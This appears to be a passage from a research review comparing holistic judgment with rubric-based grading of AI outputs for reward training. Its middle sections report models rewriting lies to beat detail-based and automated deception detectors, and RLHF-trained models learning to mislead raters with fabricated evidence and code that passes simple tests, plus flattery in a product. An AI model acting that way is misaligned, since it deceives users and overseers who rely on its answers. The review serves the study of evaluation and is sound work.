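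In the first study, 109 people judged 12 interviews, either on video or as text. Those who used detail as their cue were right 60.9% of the time, against 52.6% for those who judged freely. Seeing the speaker made no clear difference.

For the other two studies, Lob and colleagues picked videos in which the speakers' behavior was misleading. The truth tellers looked away 80% of the time and the liars only 29%. In a neutral set, both looked away about equally often. Among the 88 students in the second study, detail raters were right 83.5% of the time on the neutral videos but only 59.5% on the misleading ones, where free judgment did almost as well at 56.8%. The researchers had expected the rule to protect raters from misleading behavior, so they repeated the comparison with 143 students. In the repeat, detail raters scored 79.3% on the neutral videos and 68% on the misleading ones, while free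 judgment on the misleading videos fell to 39.4%, well below chance.

Another group in the third study applied the same cutoff to gaze aversion. They were right 52.2% of the time on the neutral videos and 19% on the misleading ones. So a cutoff does not make a bad cue useful, and raters who consistently follow a misleading cue do much worse than if they had guessed.

It is less clear why misleading behavior hurt the detail raters. They nearly always followed the cutoff, so the problem must have been in their detail scores. They may have rated accounts as less detailed when the speaker looked shifty. But detail also separated truths from lies less well in the misleading videos. The original interviewers had given the truthful and deceptive accounts average detail scores of 7.0 and 3.0 in the neutral set, and 6.5 and 4.5 in the misleading one. Part of the drop may reflect this weaker cue. Each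 set had only four truths and four lies, so a single unusual speaker could also shift the results considerably.

Much of this research shares the weakness of using few accounts. Studies 7, 8 and 9 and all three of Lob and colleagues' studies drew on one collection of about 45 student interviews. They tested hundreds of raters on a few dozen accounts, so they provide more evidence about how raters vary than about how lies vary.

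### When a liar adds the detail

Verschuere and colleagues acknowledge that their setting was narrow. The liars were following instructions and had little to lose. The statements were accounts of personal memories, and the truth tellers were willing and able to be specific. The researchers warn that liars with more at stake would be more likely to add details to seem credible.

One of the journal's reviewers had similarly written that anyone who spreads lies professionally can game detailedness. Verschuere and colleagues answered that every added detail is something an investigator could check, which researchers call the liar's dilemma. This deters liars only if someone might check, and the raters in these experiments checked nothing. Even those who scored verifiability judged only how checkable an account looked, so they were using it as a style cue. The theory behind detailedness also doesn't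 carry over easily to AI outputs, since a model answering a medical question is not recalling something it lived through.

Telling raters to judge by detail can mislead them when a lie is detailed. In *Arabic within culture forensic interviews* (Dando, Sandham and colleagues, 2024), 217 native Arabic speakers each saw one interview, either truthful or deceptive, and some were told to base their verdict on the amount of detail. Of those who received this instruction and saw the deceptive interview, only 23% recognized it as deceptive. The study used one liar and one truth teller, so it can't show how well the cue works among Arabic speakers in general. The observers also had no cutoff for the amount of detail and no second interview for comparison.

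In the experiment closest to rating AI outputs, a language model added the detail. *Effective faking of verbal deception detection with target-aligned adversarial attacks* (Kleinberg, Loconte and Verschuere, 2025) used 505 autobiographical stories. Of these, 243 were true, and people who had seen only a short summary of someone else's experience invented the other 262. The detail rule worked only weakly on the original stories. A randomly chosen true story had a 58% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen false one, compared with 71% to 72% in Studies 2 and 3, which averaged over more raters. The false stories averaged 6.23 for detail, so a cutoff of six would have let many of them pass.

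The researchers then asked GPT-4-turbo to rewrite the false stories so that they would seem true to people, without telling it about the detail rule. The difference in detail scores fell from d = 0.30 to d = 0.21, which was no longer reliably above zero but also not clearly different from 0.30. People who judged truthfulness directly did worse than chance and rated the rewritten lies as more truthful than the true stories.

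In a second experiment, 302 raters all used the detail rule, and a newer model, GPT-4o, rewrote the lies after being told that readers would take detail as a sign of truth. The raters could not tell these lies from the truths (d = −0.04). The rewritten lies scored as high for detail as the true stories, although they were about a third shorter. When GPT-4o instead rewrote the same lies to fool a word-counting program, the human raters could still tell them from the true stories (d = 0.36), so AI rewriting defeated the rule only when it was aimed at the cue.

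GPT-4o had only one attempt at each story and no feedback. In *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models*, Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues (2026) gave another model, Llama 3.3, up to ten attempts per story and showed it an automated lie detector's verdict after each one. Llama 3.3 got 90.6% of the lies past the detector, compared with 52.7% for people doing the same task.

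## The case for holistic judgment

Researchers told GPT-4o which sign of truthfulness raters relied on, so it could fake that sign. Asking raters for an overall verdict does not single out a sign to fake, and it leaves them free to react to faults that nobody foresaw. Much of the research behind the case for holistic judgment comes from education, where teachers have long disagreed about whether to grade essays against a list of criteria or as a whole, so it concerns people judging other people's work.

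### What a list leaves out

Sadler (2009), in *Indeterminacy in the use of preset criteria for assessment and grading*, argues against using lists of preset criteria to grade university work that has no single right answer, such as essays, designs and clinical consultations. In analytic grading, a teacher scores the work on several criteria that students know in advance, then combines the scores with a formula. In holistic grading, the teacher forms an impression of the whole work, grades it and gives reasons afterward.

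Sadler mainly argues that any list of criteria is a sample from a larger pool. Published lists for essays commonly have 6 to 12 criteria, but one collection compiled from them had more than 50 and was still incomplete. If a work has an important strength or fault outside the list, a teacher who follows the rules has to ignore it. The warfarin rubric would have had this problem without its line about small doses. Some qualities may never appear on any list, because experienced judges can recognize them but can't put them into words.

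According to Sadler, a list of criteria is good enough only if nobody can find or create outstanding work that falls short on some criterion, or mediocre work that does well on all of them. Training a policy against a rubric is in effect a large-scale search for answers that do well on every criterion, and the reward doesn't distinguish the good answers from the mediocre ones.

Adding up the scores can mislead even when the list is complete, because strength on one criterion can make up for weakness on another. Answer B lost only 4 of 14 points for a falsehood that could put someone in the hospital. A pharmacist would probably reject any answer that contained it, however good the rest was. Sadler suspects that experienced graders often apply vetoes like this without realizing it. They may also respond to combinations of features. Six criteria form 15 pairs, and a formula that only adds scores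 does not account for any of them. A rubric can include a veto, though, so this is a stronger argument against weighted sums than against lists.

The evidence is less developed than the argument, since Sadler drew on conversations with academics rather than experiments. The academics described work that seemed brilliant overall but did not earn top marks on every criterion. Some quietly adjusted the separate scores until the total matched the grade they thought right. A similar mismatch between overall and criterion-based judgments appears when AI judges assess the same model with and without a rubric. Kelly, Richardson and Isaacs (2022), in *Critiquing the rationales for using comparative judgement*, cite examiners marking geography papers who, like Sadler's academics, reconsidered earlier decisions once they saw the total. A completed rubric is therefore weak evidence that the rater used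 it to reach the verdict.

Sadler knew of the research in which formulas matched or beat experts, but argued that it doesn't carry over to grading. An employer can eventually find out how well an applicant does the job, but no later event reveals an essay's true grade. This difference is real, but it also weakens Sadler's case, because without such an outcome nobody can show that the holistic grade was right when the two methods disagree. AI outputs include both kinds of work, since a program can be checked with tests but a eulogy has no equivalent check.

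Holistic graders have well-documented faults too. They get tired, become harsher or more lenient as they go, and grade an ordinary essay lower after a run of excellent ones. Sadler accepts this but sees little reason to think that scoring separate criteria avoids these problems.

### Comparing two whole works

In comparative judgment, examiners see two pieces of work at a time and pick the better one. A statistical model then turns many such choices into a score for each piece. The model is closely related to the formula developers use to fit reward models. The instructions to examiners are deliberately loose. In *Multiple marking methods as alternatives to single marker analytical essay marking*, Walland and Benton (2026) told experienced English examiners to be "holistic and intuitive" and added that "gut reaction/instinct is fine".

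Supporters of holistic comparison believe that people are better at comparing things than at scoring them one by one. Comparison also removes the effect of differences in severity, since a harsh examiner and a generous one can pick the same winner. And without a rubric, experts can use everything they know about good work instead of following someone else's attempt to describe it.

The reliability figures look impressive. Reliability estimates how much of the variation in scores reflects real differences between the works rather than error, so 1 would be perfect. Kelly and colleagues cite an overview of 16 exercises in which it ranged from 0.73 to 0.99. Walland and Benton cite values of 0.61 to 0.73 for ordinary marking of 11-year-olds' work on an extended writing task.

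Some of the highest reliability figures for comparative judgement are inflated. Adaptive versions of the method use earlier verdicts to choose pairs that seem close in quality, which can make chance results look like real differences. An adaptive exercise with English essays by 16-year-olds reported a reliability of 0.97, which fell to 0.84 after correction. An exercise without adaptive pairing reached 0.72. In *Comparative judgement as a research tool* (2025), Kinnear, Jones and Davies analyzed 101 datasets and concluded that the usual reliability measure is a reasonable guide to whether different judges would agree, but that researchers should require 0.8 instead of the customary 0.7. They also found that ten comparisons per item are generally enough.

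Comparing each script ten times uses up much of the time that the method seems to save. In one exercise with primary school writing, the faster half of the comparisons took an average of 3 minutes and 15 seconds each, while marking one of the same scripts with a rubric took an estimated 15 to 20 minutes. Since each comparison covers two scripts, comparing every script ten times at that speed would take about 16 minutes per script.

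Researchers also disagree about whether comparison itself helps. Benton and Gallacher (2018), in *Is comparative judgement just a quick form of multiple marking?*, checked how well different scores for the same essays predicted the students' results on other assessments. They concluded that the number of judgments per essay and the statistical model could explain any advantage of comparative judgment. Putting two essays side by side did not seem to make an individual judgment any better. Jones (2025), in *Comparative judgement without the fancy statistics*, removed the model from published comparative studies. The simpler scores were less reliable and valid in about a fifth of cases, so the model seems to matter only some of the time, and the number of judgments remains a possible explanation. *Marking reliability studies 2017*, a report from England's exams regulator, found that none of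 marking, ranking or paired comparison was clearly best.

If Benton and Gallacher are right, a developer who collects one verdict on each pair of answers gets little of the benefit seen in schools. Training a reward model makes up for some of this by pooling verdicts on many different answers, but the model has to learn which answers are alike.

Kelly and colleagues also question the psychological argument for comparison. Supporters often quote the psychologist Donald Laming, who wrote that all judgments are comparisons, but they tend to leave out his remark that these judgments are "little better than ordinal". The early experiments on comparison used things people can take in almost at once, such as handwriting samples. With two long texts, a judge has to remember one while reading the other.

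Judges can be highly reliable and still value the wrong things. In one study that Kelly and colleagues describe, teachers and students separately compared written accounts of a chemistry experiment. Both groups were very consistent (reliability was 0.87 for teachers and 0.89 for students), but the teachers favored scientific explanation while the students favored recall of facts. Raters could be just as consistent about AI answers while preferring, say, a reassuring tone to accurate advice.

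### What developers have told raters

Developers first used comparisons because they wanted models to learn goals that people recognize but can't easily define. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) had people watch pairs of short clips of simulated robots or video games and pick the better one. They estimated that 5,000 verdicts took about five hours, or about 3.6 seconds each, which is too little time to work through a list of criteria. Anyone who could fully define "better" could also have programmed the reward directly, without collecting comparisons.

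In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai and colleagues at Anthropic used comparisons to train a chat assistant. They mostly let crowd workers decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmless" meant, because they wanted to test the training method rather than define the words.

Other instructions gave more guidance. The raters who helped train InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT, read definitions of helpful, truthful and harmless answers. For borderline cases, OpenAI suggested a holistic judgment, in which raters asked themselves which answer they would rather get from a customer assistant. In 2024 the company published its Model Spec, a long document on how its models should behave, which it said it intended to use as guidance for raters. Developers rarely publish their full current instructions. Users who click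 a thumbs-up button get no definition of a good answer, so the same model may learn from some ratings made with detailed guidance and others made with none.

### Aiming at an unwritten target

When raters judge holistically, students have no mark scheme to study. Walland and Benton mention the concern that more detailed mark schemes could narrow teaching to whatever gains marks. Holistic judgment also seems to offer some protection against gaming because raters differ, so a trick that pleases one may annoy the next.

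This protects against disclosure but not against learning through reward. Holistic verdicts depend on cues as much as other verdicts do, even though nobody has listed those cues.

Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman (2022), in *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed*, studied such cues by asking people whether a human or an AI model had written a short personal profile. Their six experiments involved 4,600 people and 7,600 profiles of the kind found on job, dating and home-rental sites. In the three main experiments, people were right 50% to 52% of the time. Paying them for accuracy or telling them after each answer whether they were right made almost no difference.

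Their guesses still followed patterns. People tended to see talk of family and the use of "I" as human, although neither was a reliable sign. They took grammatical problems as a sign of AI, but profiles with such problems were 15% less likely to come from a model. They made some use of two good cues, nonsensical and repetitive content. Jakesch and colleagues asked other people to label those features without judging who had written the profile. A rule that called a profile AI-written if at least one in three labelers found it nonsensical or repetitive was right 58.8% of the time, compared with 51.7% for direct verdicts. The rule combined the work of two or three people, so the comparison somewhat favors it. Still, the result resembles the lie-detection studies, in which people could see a useful cue but lost much of its value when they judged freely.

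The researchers then fitted models to predict people's verdicts and used them to pick out AI-written profiles that should seem human. People judged these to be human 65.7% of the time, compared with 51.6% for ordinary AI-written profiles and 51.7% for profiles written by people. The researchers did not specify which cues the models should use to predict a verdict, and some models worked directly from the text. The AI-written profiles came from language models of the GPT-3 generation, so repetition and nonsense may no longer reveal AI writing. But the weakness was in people's holistic judgment, and newer models can exploit it too, as Kleinberg and colleagues found when people freely judged lies rewritten by AI.

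Variety among raters was little protection. Agreement between people in the main experiments was only 0.07 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Treat that figure as the correlation between any two raters' verdicts. When n raters judge the same text, the share of the variation in their average verdict that comes from what they have in common is

shared part = 0.07n / (1 + 0.07(n − 1))

Shared preferences account for 7% of the variance in one rater's scores, but 88% of the variance in the average of 100 raters' scores. Averaging cancels personal quirks and leaves the shared preferences, whether sound or mistaken. This is why comparative judgment becomes reliable with many judgments, and why a reward model fitted to many people's verdicts can learn a bias that is barely visible in any one verdict.

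### More approval, no more correct answers

Jakesch and colleagues selected outputs but did not train a policy. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested how training that rewards approval affects human raters. They used two tasks in which they could check correctness independently. In one, a model answered a two-choice question about a long passage and argued for its answer. In the other, it wrote a program.

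The researchers trained the model on the reading task in two ways, each with a different reward model. One reward model was based on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users enter a prompt, see answers from two models and choose the better one. The other was based on people's judgments of answers and arguments for the same kind of reading question. For programming, the researchers had too few human ratings to fit a reward model. They observed that most of their raters wrote a few simple tests, so they rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests available. This reward correlated with human verdicts nearly as strongly (0.59) as the humans' verdicts correlated with one another (0.63).

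Thirty-five people with experience in reading and question answering, many of them teachers, writers or editors, then judged the reading answers. Ten students with Python experience judged the programs. They did not know whether an output came from before or after training. The last column of the table covers questions that the model got wrong both times.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Raters' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after |
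|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, Chatbot Arena preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Reading, judgments of similar answers | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases, and in the second, raters did worse than chance. They weren't making less effort. Raters on the reading task used their full three minutes before and after the model's training, and raters on the programming task spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them.

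The outputs had become harder to judge. The trained reading model invented more convincing evidence and stopped contradicting itself halfway through an argument. The trained programming model wrote code that was hard to follow, so raters relied more on their own tests. Those tests were a checkable cue, but incorrect programs often passed all of them because the model had learned to pass the kind of test that people tend to write.

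These were small models, even for 2024, and the time limits were tight. The reading passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or well over 3,000 words, which few people can read in three minutes. Raters also judged only whether an output was correct, not how good it was overall. No group used a rubric or a single-cue rule, so the experiment does not show that either would have done better. Still, it is evidence that a reward based on ordinary users' overall preferences can make wrong answers more persuasive without anyone intending it. When Wen and colleagues trained the model on actual correctness instead, correctness rose and its wrong answers misled people far less often.

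Length, confidence and flattery appear to have the same effect. Wen and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people approved flawed answers because they were long-winded, assertive or flattering. They also describe an experiment in which training against a reward model based on Stack Exchange upvotes produced longer answers of lower quality. The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025 showed that flattery can spread through a product with hundreds of millions of users. A developer could tell raters to ignore length and tone, but each warning adds a written criterion and makes the judgment less holistic.

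### Would experts do better?

Defenders of holistic judgment can reply that these raters were rushed and knew too little. Experts with enough time might notice what others miss, and might do better still with help from colleagues or AI tools. Wen and colleagues' results count against part of this reply. The judgments behind the second reading reward came from people who had no time limit and were told to do their best, yet training on them still made wrong answers more convincing. The programming raters had relevant skills and could run the code. Wen and colleagues also point out that researchers have rarely tested AI assistance, such as written critiques or debates between models, on errors subtle enough to mislead people.

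*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested how far experts agree by asking ten AI safety researchers, with between six months and four years of experience, to judge research proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. Four researchers scored each proposal, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. They had written guidance and marked each proposal's aims and approach separately, but the study measured agreement using their overall scores, which ranged from 1 (comparable to typical AI output) to 5 (comparable to the work of a full-time safety researcher).

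Before the discussions, a researcher's preference between two proposals matched other researchers' preferences 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Afterward, overall agreement was 49%. Agreement was higher, at 68%, for preferences that researchers still held with strong confidence after discussion, but these made up only 65 of the 353 comparisons.

Baig and colleagues then kept 92 pairs in which a confident researcher had scored one proposal at least two points higher than the other. They estimate that other researchers agree with that preference 77% of the time. The best AI judge they tested, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time. This supports using experts on clear cases, though experts can agree and still be wrong, and nobody carried out the proposals to see which would have worked. The experts also had an easier task than raters whose past verdicts have trained the policy, because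 training had not shaped these proposals to win the experts' approval.

The schedule allowed about six minutes per proposal for individual scoring and four for discussion. More time might have helped, since 17% of the disagreements arose because one researcher had misread the text. The largest group, 23%, came from different expectations about things like how well a technique would generalize, which neither more time nor a list of criteria would easily resolve. Another 21% arose because researchers weighted or combined importance, tractability and novelty differently. Fixed weights would settle such disagreements in advance, although someone would still have to choose the weights.

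## The case for rubrics with many criteria

A rubric fixes the criteria and their weights before anyone reads an answer, so raters who see the same features in the answer must give it the same score. Supporters argue that even an incomplete list of criteria, if people can read and amend it, is a better training target than an overall verdict given for unknown reasons. Almost all the evidence that rubrics improve trained models comes from studies that used AI judges. The evidence on people using rubrics comes mostly from education and medical training, with a few recent experiments on AI outputs.

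### How a rubric becomes a reward

The warfarin rubric had three good features and one bad one. In general, the judge sets c to 1 for each feature that the answer has and to 0 for each one that it lacks, and every feature has a weight w. Mahmoud and colleagues compute the reward as

reward = (Σ w × c for good features + Σ |w| × (1 − c) for bad features) / Σ |w| for all features

Suppose a third answer to the warfarin question warns about bleeding and recommends asking a pharmacist, but names no safer painkiller.

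| Criterion | Weight | Present? | Points earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warns that ibuprofen raises the bleeding risk | +5 | yes | 5 of 5 |
| Suggests a safer painkiller | +3 | no | 0 of 3 |
| Advises asking a pharmacist or doctor | +2 | yes | 2 of 2 |
| Claims that a small dose is harmless | −4 | no | 4 of 4 |

The answer earns 11 of 14 points, or 0.79, which puts it between answer A (0.86) and answer B (0.71).

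*Co-Evolving Policy and Rubric via Capability Awareness for Open-Ended Generation* (2026) uses another version of the formula, which treats bad features as deductions and divides by the positive weights alone. It would give the third answer 7/10 and a blank answer 0, whereas the first formula gives a blank answer 0.29 for not making the false claim. The choice makes little difference to training algorithms that compare each answer only with others to the same question, as many do, because both formulas rank those answers in the same order. It matters more when a developer averages scores over many questions, because under the first formula a rubric with heavy penalties gives a blank answer more points.

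Gunjal and colleagues had AI models write a separate rubric for each medical question, with an average of 7.5 criteria. One question is how much sodium bicarbonate to give a 65 kg patient with severe acidosis in the first four hours. The standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents, but the reference answer recommends starting with about 150 because correcting the acidity too fast is risky. In their weighted-sum method, essential criteria count 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3 and pitfalls 0.9. An answer that recommends the full 780 without a warning could meet four of the seven criteria and earn 2.7 of 5.3 points, a score of 0.51. Sadler's objection to adding up scores therefore applies to rubrics that developers use. Training would still favor a safe answer that met every criterion, since it would score 1.0, but only if the model being trained sometimes produced one.

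### Why supporters want explicit criteria

A developer who dislikes what a rubric rewards can read it, find the gap and add a criterion. Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025) did this in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* when the model they were training sometimes wrote an overview of an answer instead of the answer. They added a criterion to every checklist that asked whether the response addressed the request directly, without padding and in a suitable tone. A developer training on holistic verdicts would have had to collect new comparisons and rely on raters to reject the overviews.

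Rubrics also let non-experts apply an expert's knowledge. A rater with no medical training can't tell whether an answer about bicarbonate is safe, but can check whether it recommends about 150 milliequivalents over four hours. Gunjal and colleagues recommend writing every criterion so that a judge can check it without specialist knowledge. A doctor could then write one rubric per question, and cheaper raters or an AI judge could apply it to the thousands of answers from a training run.

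Rubrics with many criteria also let developers audit the scores. When two raters disagree, their completed rubrics show which criteria they disagree on, which overall verdicts alone would not. The same detail helps diagnose a model. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026) used criteria written by experts and found that the strongest model met all of them on only 40.4% of tasks, while five models did so on fewer than 5%. In a related test of AI agents, individual criteria revealed specific faults, such as stopping before the last page of search results.

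Finally, rubrics extend reinforcement learning to tasks that no program can check, such as writing a legal memo or explaining treatment options. They can help even when a correct answer exists, because checking only the final answer ignores the reasoning behind it. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes rubrics that penalize faulty steps in mathematical solutions even when the final answer is correct.

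### What training on rubrics has achieved

Gunjal and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, with several kinds of reward, all from an AI judge. In the simplest, the judge scored each answer from 1 to 10 without a rubric. Compared with this baseline, the best rubric method raised scores by up to 31% in relative terms on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test.

HealthBench (Arora et al., 2025) has 5,000 clinical conversations and about 48,000 criteria, which clinicians wrote and AI judges apply. It measures how well a model meets written criteria, which is what rubric training teaches, and GPT-4o-mini both supplied the training reward and scored the HealthBench responses. The smaller gain on the multiple-choice test is therefore more convincing than the larger gain on HealthBench.

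In another experiment, the researchers used 3,500 HealthBench conversations for training and 1,000 others for testing. An AI judge again applied all the rubrics, including those that clinicians had written.

| What the AI judge used during training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| No rubric or reference answer | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
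| A rubric that clinicians wrote | 34.8% |
| A rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |

Showing the judge a reference answer added 7.8 points, and turning a reference answer into a rubric added another 4.2. A rubric written without a reference answer was barely better than the reference answer alone. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from giving the judge expert knowledge, and a smaller part from splitting that knowledge into criteria.

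All three rubric methods in the table were hybrids that ended in one overall mark. An overall mark also worked better overall than a weighted sum in the main experiments. But in studies of people, fixed formulas have usually done at least as well as experts who combine the information by judgment. AI judges may be better than people at combining information, or the researchers' hand-picked weights may have been poor. Removing the importance labels from the criteria did no harm in a further test (38.8% without them, 37.2% with them), which is similar to Dawes's success with equal weights.

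Viswanathan and colleagues ran a cleaner test of whether a checklist helps. They had a large model write checklists for 130,000 requests people had sent to chatbots. To find criteria that mattered, the large model first read answers of varying quality and listed the ways they could fail. The model being trained then wrote two answers to each request. An AI judge scored both on every criterion from 0 to 100, and a program also checked the criteria that were precise enough. The model being trained then learned to prefer the answer with the higher weighted average.

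The table compares the resulting model with the original one, with a model trained on the same AI judge's overall scores, and with one trained on Skywork, a leading reward model.

| Test | Original model | AI judge, no checklist | Skywork reward model | Checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FollowBench: all constraints met | 71.4% | 70.3% | 69.5% | 75.3% |
| InFoBench: requirements met | 78.1% | 76.1% | 82.0% | 84.1% |
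| Arena-Hard: wins against GPT-4 | 51.3% | 51.0% | 55.1% | 54.6% |
| AlpacaEval: wins against GPT-4 | 33.5% | 28.8% | 44.8% | 36.2% |

Training with the same judge worked much better when the judge had a checklist. Compared with the reward model, the checklist did better on the two tests that count how many stated requirements an answer meets but worse on the two that compare answers' overall quality, so the paper's title is too broad. Checklist scores were also less accurate than Skywork's at predicting which of two answers people prefer, especially on safety, where they were right 71.4% of the time and Skywork's 93.0%.

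The largest gains in 2026 came from changing how the judge gives credit. In *MetaRubric*, Fan and Yoon (2026) had an AI judge score each criterion separately on whether the answer satisfied it, whether the required content was there, and whether evidence supported it, and counted only the lowest of the three scores. They also revised the rubrics during training. Accuracy on PubMedQA, a test of biomedical questions, was 6.0 to 20.4 points higher than after training with an ordinary judge and fixed rubrics. On the harder part of HealthBench, the gain was only 2.5 to 3.2 points. These gains also suggest how much standard rubric training had missed.

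Expert-written criteria don't guarantee a large gain. *Autorubric* (2026) describes a small training run on about 320 prompts with an AI judge. The average rubric score rose from 0.774 to 0.825 and then declined. Style, phrasing and format improved most, but the trained model still failed some criteria about content and facts. Gains on a separate test were not statistically significant.

All of these results depend on the AI judge applying the criteria as a person would. Mahmoud and colleagues compared three leading models with human graders, criterion by criterion. The models scored between 79.4 and 81.3 out of 100 on macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognizing met and unmet criteria. The researchers say this is within the range of agreement between humans reported for HealthBench and for PRBench, a similar benchmark. So even physicians don't always agree on whether an answer meets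 a written criterion.

### Whether rubrics help people agree

Many educational studies compare analytic with holistic scoring. The holistic graders often have written descriptions of each grade, so they have less discretion than raters who just pick the better answer.

Reviews of research on rubrics give them only modest support. Jönsson and Balan (2018), in *Analytic or Holistic*, cite a 2007 review by Jonsson and Svingby in which most rubric-based assessments fell short of acceptable reliability. A later review they cite found that rubrics can be reliable if the criteria are clear and focused and the raters have enough training. Reddy and Andrade (2010), in *A review of rubric use in higher education*, concluded that rubrics can lead raters to a fairly common interpretation of students' work, but called for more research on validity.

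Individual studies have produced mixed results. Jönsson and Balan had 24 teachers grade the English writing of four students. Teachers who graded each assignment as it arrived and then chose a final grade agreed 66% of the time, compared with 46% for those who judged all the work at once. The first group split the work by assignment rather than by criterion, though people often cite results like this as support for analytic scoring.

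*A Retrospective Cohort Analysis Comparing Analytic and Holistic Marking Rubrics* covers 325 manuscripts by medical students. Two markers' scores differed by an average of 6.6 points under a holistic rubric and 3.5 points under an analytic one, and fewer manuscripts needed a third marker under the analytic rubric. However, the school used the holistic rubric from 2016 to 2018 and the analytic one from 2019 to 2021. The gap between markers had already shrunk from 8.0 to 5.6 points before the change, and was 5.0 in the first year after it, so the new rubric may explain only part of the improvement. In *Assessor experience, not rubric type, determines grading reliability in biosciences coursework*, Chamberlain, Francis and Herrick (2026) found no significant difference between holistic and analytic scores for the same essays. Experienced assessors came closer to the final grade than inexperienced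 ones with either kind of guidance.

Results from tests of practical medical skills are just as mixed. In *Assessing the Assessment in Emergency Care Training*, a checklist had poor reliability and its scores were not clearly related to scores on a knowledge test (a correlation of 0.14), while an overall performance rating did somewhat better (0.27). But *Objective structured assessment of technical competence in transthoracic echocardiography* found a checklist more reliable than overall ratings when examiners assessed 45 physicians doing heart scans. That checklist used five-point scales instead of yes-or-no items, which may explain the difference. Splitting a judgment into criteria can clearly help raters, but the wording, the scale and the raters' experience seem to matter at least as much.

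### Lawyers with and without a rubric

The most direct comparison of rubrics and holistic judgment for AI outputs is *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026). In this study, 51 practicing lawyers judged legal work by Claude Opus 4.6 on 30 tasks, such as drafting counterarguments to a brief. For each task, the researchers told the model to produce one excellent, one good and one intermediate output, so the three had an intended order of quality. On some tasks, a lawyer scored the outputs one at a time with a rubric written by legal experts. On others, the lawyer saw the outputs in pairs and picked the better one in each pair.

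Pairwise choices matched the intended order 66.9% of the time. Rubric scores matched it only 54.2% of the time, counting ties as half, even though raters spent a median of 4.7 minutes scoring each output and only 1.9 minutes comparing each pair. The eight AI judges the researchers tested also did better with comparisons.

This is a poor result for rubrics, but the experiment has several limitations. The better outputs were usually longer. When the researchers reversed which output was longer in 300 comparisons, they estimated that about 66% of the lawyers' advantage over chance was associated with length. Removing that share of the advantage would lower the main result to roughly 56%, close to the rubric's figure, although length may be part of quality in legal work. The instructions to the model also varied qualities such as nuance and depth of analysis, which the rubrics were not necessarily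 designed to measure. And the rubric group scored outputs one at a time while the other group saw them side by side, so the effect of using a rubric can't be separated from the effect of comparing outputs. Yang and colleagues suggest combining the two, with a rubric guiding the comparison.

Raters in *RubricBench* (2026) used rubrics to compare pairs of answers. They were right 92.0% of the time with rubrics written by people, but only 61.0% of the time with rubrics written by a Gemini model. An AI judge's accuracy fell by a similar amount, from 83.0% to 54.0%. No group judged without a rubric, so we don't know how much a good rubric helps, but the human raters did not do much better than chance with the model's rubrics. This seems to conflict with Gunjal and colleagues' finding that model-written rubrics trained a policy as well as clinicians' rubrics did. However, the best model-written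 rubrics in that study came from a model that had seen a reference answer.

Researchers can also derive rubrics from holistic judgments. For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), experts compared pairs of AI-written research reports and agreed with one another 71.4% of the time. Researchers then used these preferences to train a model to write rubrics. The preferred report scored higher under these rubrics in 65.7% of new cases. Deriving rubrics this way makes the criteria visible, but any bias in the experts' preferences can also become a criterion.

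If people write a rubric and an AI judge applies it, the people and the judge also have to understand it in the same way. *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (Huynh, Shelby and colleagues, 2026) compared AI judges with existing human ratings. For one set of student essays, GPT-4o's rankings correlated with human rankings at 0.44 for overall quality and at 0.36 to 0.50 for individual criteria, each scored separately. Adding examples and context raised the range for individual criteria to 0.47–0.55. The same changes lowered agreement on three of the five criteria for another judge, Llama 3.1, so a rubric that works well with one judge may need rewriting for another.

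### Many criteria or one?

The main weakness of a single-cue rule is that the cue often fails to separate two answers. In Yang and colleagues' data, about three quarters of the comparisons on an individual criterion were ties. A rater who followed one such criterion and guessed whenever it tied would be right only about 62.5% of the time (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5), even if the criterion favored the better answer whenever it didn't tie. The best criterion on a list may separate more pairs than the average one, but a rater with a full rubric can use the other criteria when one ties.

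Those other criteria can also outweigh the best one. Suppose a rubric gives 5 points for agreeing with the drug's leaflet and 1 point each for ten minor criteria, such as clear headings and a friendly tone. An answer that contradicts the leaflet still beats one that agrees with it if it meets six more of the minor criteria. Raising the leaflet's weight to 11 prevents this, because the minor criteria then matter only when both answers agree with the leaflet or both contradict it. If every weight in a rubric is larger than all the smaller ones put together, the rubric makes the same choices as take-the-best. Supporters of long rubrics and supporters of simple rules therefore disagree about how much weight the minor criteria deserve and whether checking them is worth the effort.

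An AI judge needs more computing time to apply a longer rubric. Scoring the answers to Viswanathan and colleagues' 130,000 requests took about four days on eight high-end processors. A human rater has to keep paying attention, and each extra criterion is another chance to make a mistake. A rater who marks each criterion correctly 90% of the time, with independent errors, gets all eight criteria in a rubric right only 43% of the time. Many of those errors would not change which answer wins, but they would reduce the accuracy of the item-by-item record that makes rubrics attractive to audit.

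A shorter rubric may be a reasonable compromise. When Gunjal and colleagues trained a model using only the essential criteria, it scored 34.9% on HealthBench, compared with 37.2% using the full rubrics. Leaving out the minor criteria lowered the score, but because an AI judge did the scoring, the experiment couldn't test whether a shorter list would help a tired human rater.

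## When a cue stops being informative because it is rewarded

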